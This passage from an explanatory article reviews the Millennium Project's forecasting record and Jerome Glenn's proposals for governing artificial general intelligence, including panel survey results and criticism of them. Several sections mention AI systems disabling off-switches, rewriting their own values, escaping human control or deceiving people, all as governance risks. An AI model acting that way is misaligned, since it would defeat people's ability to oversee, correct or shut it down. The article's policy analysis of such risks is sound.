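| China | 1,500 | 1,660 | 1,410 |
| India | 1,300 | 1,450 | 1,370 |
| United States | 300 | 312 | 330 |
| Brazil | 230 | 242 | 210 |
| Mexico | 140 | 155 | 125 |
| Japan | 130 | 134 | 127 |
| Iran | 105 | 135 | 85 |

The panel forecast population more accurately than an assumption of constant growth did for the world and for every country except the United States. Its largest error was for Iran, where its forecast was almost a quarter too high. The result is respectable, but constant growth is a weak benchmark, since birth rates were already falling in much of the world and a demographer would have allowed for that. Population also changes slowly, so accurate population forecasts are little evidence of skill at forecasting technology or politics.

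Gordon looked back more casually at the 1964 RAND study. He counted its forecasts of organ transplants and automated translation among its successes, and those of fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars among its failures. He also cited a 1970 review that found forecasts of science and technology more accurate than those of politics or social behaviour. Many of the Project's questions are about politics and social behaviour.

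### Environmental security

The Project makes large claims about its influence. In an article for its thirtieth anniversary, The Millennium Project (2026) called itself "instrumental in putting environmental security on the world's agenda". Environmental security means treating environmental damage as a threat to safety and peace, for example when a shared river runs dry. The Project also said it encouraged armed forces to address such risks and helped add the environment to the UN agreements that govern troops stationed in a host country.

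The UN and the Pentagon had taken up environmental security before the Project existed. The UN's Brundtland Commission discussed environmental stress as a source of conflict in its 1987 report, and the Pentagon had a senior official for environmental security from 1993. The Project may well have spread the idea further through its reports and Nodes. The claim about troop agreements is easier to test because it is more specific, but the article does not identify an agreement that changed or an official who credits the Project.

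### Collective intelligence and prediction markets

Glenn sees the surveys, reports and Nodes as parts of a larger system. In *Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, he argues that leaders usually consult three sources of help separately: people with insight, stored information, and software such as computer models. He wants to link them so that each keeps changing the others. An expert's comment might lead an editor to correct a report, the correction might show that a model needs updating, and the model's new results might start another discussion among the experts.

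In January 2013 the Project launched the Global Futures Intelligence System, a website that combined the 15 Global Challenges, the methods handbook and Real-Time Delphi software. Anyone with access could suggest changes. The Project assumed that each challenge would have about 100 reviewers, at least three of whom would respond to a suggestion within 24 hours. It had already built systems for clients including the Kuwait Oil Company and the Kuwaiti prime minister's office.

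Glenn's argument for linking the three sources is sensible, since an uncorrected report soon goes out of date. But he defines collective intelligence as producing "better decisions than any of these elements acting alone", which assumes the benefit he needs to demonstrate. He doesn't compare decisions made with and without such a system.

Prediction markets do not meet his definition. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, traders collectively give the event roughly a 60% chance. Glenn objects that prediction markets, like Wikipedia and averages of expert opinion, "only give a slice in time", because they lack continual feedback between people, information and software.

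This is hard to defend as a description of markets, because prices change whenever traders learn something. In the summer of 2003, traders were betting on whether John Poindexter, a Pentagon official, would leave his post by the end of August. The price rose to about 80 out of 100 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, drifted down towards 50 as nothing happened, and closed at 96 on the day he issued a resignation letter. The market provided continuous feedback, faster than most expert panels could.

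Glenn's point is stronger if he means that a market price comes without reasons. A minister who learns that a water crisis has a 60% chance still does not know what would cause it or how to prevent it, and researchers can ask a Delphi panel about both. Markets also need questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, which rules out much of what the Project studies. *Predicting the future is easy*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, raises a similar doubt about how useful crowd forecasts are for real decisions, though it finds the methods promising.

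Every market contract is eventually settled, so traders find out whether they were right, an advantage the Project could borrow. In his Delphi chapter, Gordon suggested giving panellists prizes or public credit when their forecasts proved accurate.

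## What does Glenn do now, and what does he argue about AGI?

As of December 2026, Glenn, 81, still runs the Millennium Project as chief executive and acting chair of its board. He also chairs an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The Club of Rome, an international group that studies long-term global problems, recently made him a member.

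Most of his current work concerns AGI. *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry* (Di Berardo, 2026) announced him as a speaker on the subject at a forum in Bangkok on 4 December. He is also recruiting experts for a Real-Time Delphi, the Project's online survey without rounds, on whether AGI will bring societies together or pull them apart by 2035. The survey stays open until 31 December (Di Berardo, *Deadline extended*, 2026). The Project will turn the answers into scenarios for its Nodes to discuss in national workshops.

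### Narrow, general and super

Glenn divides AI into three stages. The definitions in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) are, in short:

- **Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI)** has limited purposes, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car. Glenn puts the chatbots of the early 2020s in this group.
- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** would learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, solving new problems as well as people do or better.
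- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** would set its own goals and act beyond human control and understanding.

This definition of AGI is stricter than most. A system could match people at most mental work without changing its own code, but Glenn's case for early regulation depends on AGI being able to change its code.

### From *Future Mind* to the European Commission

Glenn wrote about AI long before AGI became a common term. In *Future Mind* (1989), he argued that people would build more technology into their bodies while their surroundings became intelligent enough to respond to them. Eventually the line between person and machine would blur, and he called the result "conscious technology".

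His later work deals more with jobs. *Work/Technology 2050*, a Millennium Project study from 2020, includes a scenario called "If Humans Were Free", about a "self-actualization economy" in which people no longer need a job to earn a living or to respect themselves. In Imagining the Digital Future, a collection of expert forecasts, Glenn hoped this transition would be under way by 2040. He compares narrow AI to the systems that keep a body breathing and digesting without conscious effort. If machines ran a city's infrastructure the same way, its people could decide how else to spend their time.

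Glenn accepts that earlier technological revolutions created more jobs than they destroyed, but gives seven reasons why AGI will be different. Most concern speed and spread. Technology changes faster, new technologies reinforce one another, and the internet spreads them everywhere at once. Those reasons would make the adjustment more painful but would not stop new jobs from appearing. His last reason is much stronger, because if machines can learn how people do their work and then do it better, they can take the new jobs too.

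The move to AGI governance began with two small commissions. The Millennium Project reported an unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and a contract for Glenn to write a paper for the European Commission. The paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, describes three ways AGI might develop. AGI could evolve alongside humanity under international rules, or merge with people through brain implants, much as Glenn had imagined in *Future Mind*. In the third, bad case, countries, companies and criminals each build their own AGIs, and a superintelligence emerges from their interactions without anyone noticing.

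### The three-phase study

The Project then ran a larger study. Phase 1 collected the views of 55 AI experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. Some people gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the organisers took the views of others from online statements, according to The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report. The 2026 press release loosely describes these as interviews. The publisher's description of the resulting book names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the 55, though they may not all have taken part.

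Phase 2 was a Real-Time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Panellists rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models for a global system.

Sources put the size of this panel at 225, 229, 299 or 335. According to the Phase 2 report, 338 people signed in and 229 answered at least one question, so 229 is the best figure. The other numbers have different explanations:

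- **225**, which appears in Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026), probably comes from a slip in the report, which also puts the number who gave no answers at 113. That would leave 225.
- **335**, in The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), is close to the number who signed in, so it seems to include people who only looked.
- **299**, in Mindplex's *State of the Future 20.0*, matches neither count.

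The number of countries also differs between the report (65) and the publisher's description of the book (47). The report's list of participants covers 47 countries, so the figure of 65 probably includes the countries of people who signed in without answering.

The highest-rated requirements were about keeping people in control. The figures below are the shares of panellists who gave an item 9 or 10 out of 10:

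- An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention: 75%
- It must identify itself as AI, never as a person: 74%
- Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change it: 73%
- People and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks the rules: 70%

Fewer panelists gave top scores to enforcement measures: 47% for unscheduled inspections, 40% for random UN access to an AGI's code, and 33% for a log of its use, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Only 29% gave a top score to continuous auditing by software inside the AGI, although Glenn considers this essential for a system that keeps changing. The figures leave out scores of 7 or 8, so many more panelists may have thought these measures useful but not vital. Even so, the panel agreed more on what an AGI should do than on how to check its compliance.

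The five governance models finished close together. The percentages here come from the report's counts of answers, with between 179 and 190 people rating each model:

| Model | High or very high effectiveness | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks for existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
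| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| UN agency with separate divisions for ANI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

A UN agency therefore did about as well as a decentralised system. This only weakly supports Glenn's preference for UN involvement, especially as he, Gordon and several other Project leaders were on the panel. Of the panel members who gave their gender, 76% were male, and only 3% of the whole panel came from Africa.

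Glenn was one of five people who wrote scenarios to 2035 for Phase 3. The others were the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the futurists Mariana Todorova, David Wood and José Cordeiro. The scenarios range from "Humanity Gets Lucky", in which countries cooperate early, to "Too Little, Too Late", in which institutions fail. In "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", institutions adapt and AI systems gain rights.

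Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) covers the first two phases of the study and adds the self-actualization scenario. *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page report that The Millennium Project released on 15 August 2026, covers all three phases.

### The panel for the Council of Presidents

The study led to Glenn's most prominent current role. The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), which dates from 1992, consists of people who have held the Assembly's one-year presidency. The Council can only advise, though Wood's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which can amend and delay laws. In its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), the Council was still hoping for permanent observer status at the Assembly.

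The Council asked Glenn to form and chair a panel on AGI. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists the other members, who served as individuals:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning
- Stuart Russell, a British AI researcher and textbook author
- Lan Xue, a Chinese scholar of technology policy
- Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype
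- Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria
- José Villalobos of Costa Rica
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea
- Renan Araujo of Brazil

Bengio and Russell give the panel scientific credibility, but the panel is not an independent check on the Project's conclusions, because Russell had answered the Phase 2 survey and Todorova wrote one of the scenarios.

The panel released its report on 28 May 2025. It warned that AGI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack power grids and banks, or concentrate wealth and power in very few hands. People might also lose control of it permanently. The panel called for a special session of the General Assembly to consider four proposals, and none of them had become a working institution by late 2026:

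- **A global observatory** would track progress towards AGI and warn governments of danger. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI that could do part of this job.
- **A certification system** would check that an AGI is secure, controllable and not deceptive. The Project was still promoting this idea in October 2026.
- **A framework convention** would set shared aims and "red lines", with stricter rules for riskier systems. Villalobos is leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute.
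- **A feasibility study for a UN AGI agency** still needs sponsors. In Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), slides for a briefing to the Council in May, he suggested that a group of willing countries commission it.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes how the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Governments had already agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so the timing isn't evidence that Glenn's report prompted the decision.

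Bengio, a member of Glenn's panel, co-chairs the UN's main scientific body on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its preliminary findings shortly before the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. AGI is not at the top of the UN panel's agenda. In a message included in Glenn's May slides, Bengio explains that the UN panel has no AGI working group and that its members worry much more about current harms, inequality and concentrated power. He expected the panel to discuss AI deception but not the loss of control that might follow. Resistance to the topic came from ordinary academics as well as members with industry ties, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain it.

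### Why rules must come first

Glenn's argument has five steps:

1. An AGI could keep rewriting its code and become more capable.
2. At some point it could turn into an ASI, perhaps before anyone noticed.
3. People could not control an ASI, so their only chance to shape it is to set the "initial conditions" of the AGI that comes before it.
4. Those conditions must apply everywhere, because one badly designed AGI could be enough to cause a disaster.
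5. Treaties take years, so governments have to start before AGI exists.

The initial conditions would include agreed values, an off-switch the system cannot disable, human supervision of any copying, and records that let investigators reconstruct a decision. Auditors would check these conditions before a government issued a licence, and a UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure. Software would have to audit the AGI continuously, because its code keeps changing and a yearly inspection like a financial audit would not be enough.

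Glenn does not expect developers to do all this unprompted. In a January 2026 essay, he points out that a company may feel morally obliged to reach AGI first because it trusts itself more than its rivals. If each rival thinks the same, all of them speed up and cut corners, even though none intends harm.

The essay also compares AI to a growing child. Parents decide what a young child (ANI) wears and eats, but they have only some control over a teenager (AGI) and none over an adult (ASI). Parents who want to raise a good adult therefore concentrate on the change from childhood to adolescence, and governments should do the same with the change from ANI to AGI.

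The analogy makes the timing easy to understand, but it assumes that early influence lasts. Unlike a teenager, Glenn's AGI can rewrite its own code, possibly including the values its makers gave it. He needs a reason to think a system would keep its initial conditions as it improved. The European Commission paper is inconsistent about how much those conditions matter. In the abstract, they "will determine" whether ASI benefits humanity, but later Glenn writes that they will "determine or at least influence" the outcome. The weaker claim is easier to defend and still gives governments a reason to act.

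Some of his evidence should also be read with care. The May slides include a claim that half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance of human extinction through loss of control. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted more than 4,000 people, but fewer than 200 answered that question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

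### Is AGI too vague to regulate?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the whole idea of AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term has no precise meaning, that companies define it to suit themselves, and that its promise of future abundance helps these companies avoid accountability now.

Events in 2026 support them on the definition. In September, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition or test. The same month, Donald Trump told the UN that the US government now calls AI "super intelligence" in all official documents (Landymore, *Trump Addresses United Nations*, 2026). Glenn uses that term for the last and most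 dangerous stage, so a treaty based on his three terms would confuse people from the start.

Glenn's use of the term "AGI" has also changed. His UN panel defined it as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, and didn't mention rewriting code. By May 2026 he had divided AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" matches people across varied tasks, and he noted that some think it already exists. "Mid AGI" improves itself by rewriting its code, and "later AGI" is turning into ASI.

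The division partly answers the objection because it replaces one vague threshold with more specific ones. The same slides include a better answer, which Glenn credits to the head of Microsoft AI. Under this proposal, a system should be shut down when it can, without human involvement, improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Regulators could test for those four abilities without agreeing on what AGI means.

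They could also start with present-day systems. One Phase 2 panellist noted that deepfakes and computer security are problems for AI in general. Rules on both, and on who pays when AI causes damage, would be useful even if Hanna and Bender are right.

### Could a UN body keep up?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Glenn's own panellists. They pointed out that the UN had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or land mines, or made countries keep their promises on greenhouse gases. One called existing institutions "dangerously slow". Another argued that mandatory registration would drive developers into secrecy, and that offering early access to advanced chips would be a better way to get them to accept monitoring.

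Glenn concedes much of this. In the European Commission paper he reviews seven governance models and finds a serious weakness in each. He thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would probably be too static, and one like the UN's climate science panel would produce reports without governing anything. He prefers a "TransInstitution", an organisation bringing together governments, companies, universities and others, but thinks it would be the hardest to set up because the concept is so new.

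Glenn also acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits, because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code, is not smarter than people, and reacts in ways scientists understand. A Phase 2 panellist added that inspectors can physically examine nuclear material, which is much harder with software. Yet the Cold War is Glenn's main reason for hope. He argues that people once thought a third world war was inevitable, and that shared fear produced agreements that helped prevent it. That success is only modest encouragement if AGI is as much harder to manage as he believes.

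Glenn would leave most enforcement to national governments and use AI to monitor AI. In the most hopeful scenario in his European Commission paper, the UN agency has its own AGI because only an AGI can track what other AGIs are doing. But the agency would first need an AGI it could trust, and the agency is meant to work out how to produce one.

Timing is an even bigger problem. When critics said that early rules would stifle development, Glenn replied in the same paper that international rules would take ten years or more, too long to block early work. That reply answers the critics but undermines his plan, which requires rules to be in place before AGI arrives. In May 2026 he estimated that self-improving AGI could be two to five years away, or between 2028 and 2031. A treaty that took ten years from then would not be ready until 2036.

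Glenn argues that governments must move faster than they ever have. The Millennium Project quotes him warning that a "business-as-usual" approach could let AGI spread across the internet and make later regulation irrelevant. According to Di Berardo's *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026), he also argued in an interview recorded that July that there are already signs of emerging ASI. If he is right, some of the time for setting initial conditions has already passed.

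### Would the major powers agree?

A treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes President Trump telling foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. His opposition would plainly extend to a licensing system that could keep a company's product off the market.

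Talks between the US and China give Glenn more support. In his July interview, he described quiet moves towards a "G2" agreement between Washington and Beijing to contain their race. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control.

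These talks are evidence for Glenn's claim that fear can lead rivals to negotiate. So far they have not produced the audits, licences or inspections he wants. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

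A two-country deal would probably be quicker to negotiate than a UN convention, and it would cover most of the companies closest to AGI. It would not meet Glenn's requirement that the rules apply everywhere, since a developer in a third country could still build an AGI without the right initial conditions. But it could give the UN a text to build on. Glenn once made a similar suggestion, that the European Union draft its own treaty to speed up agreement among everyone else.
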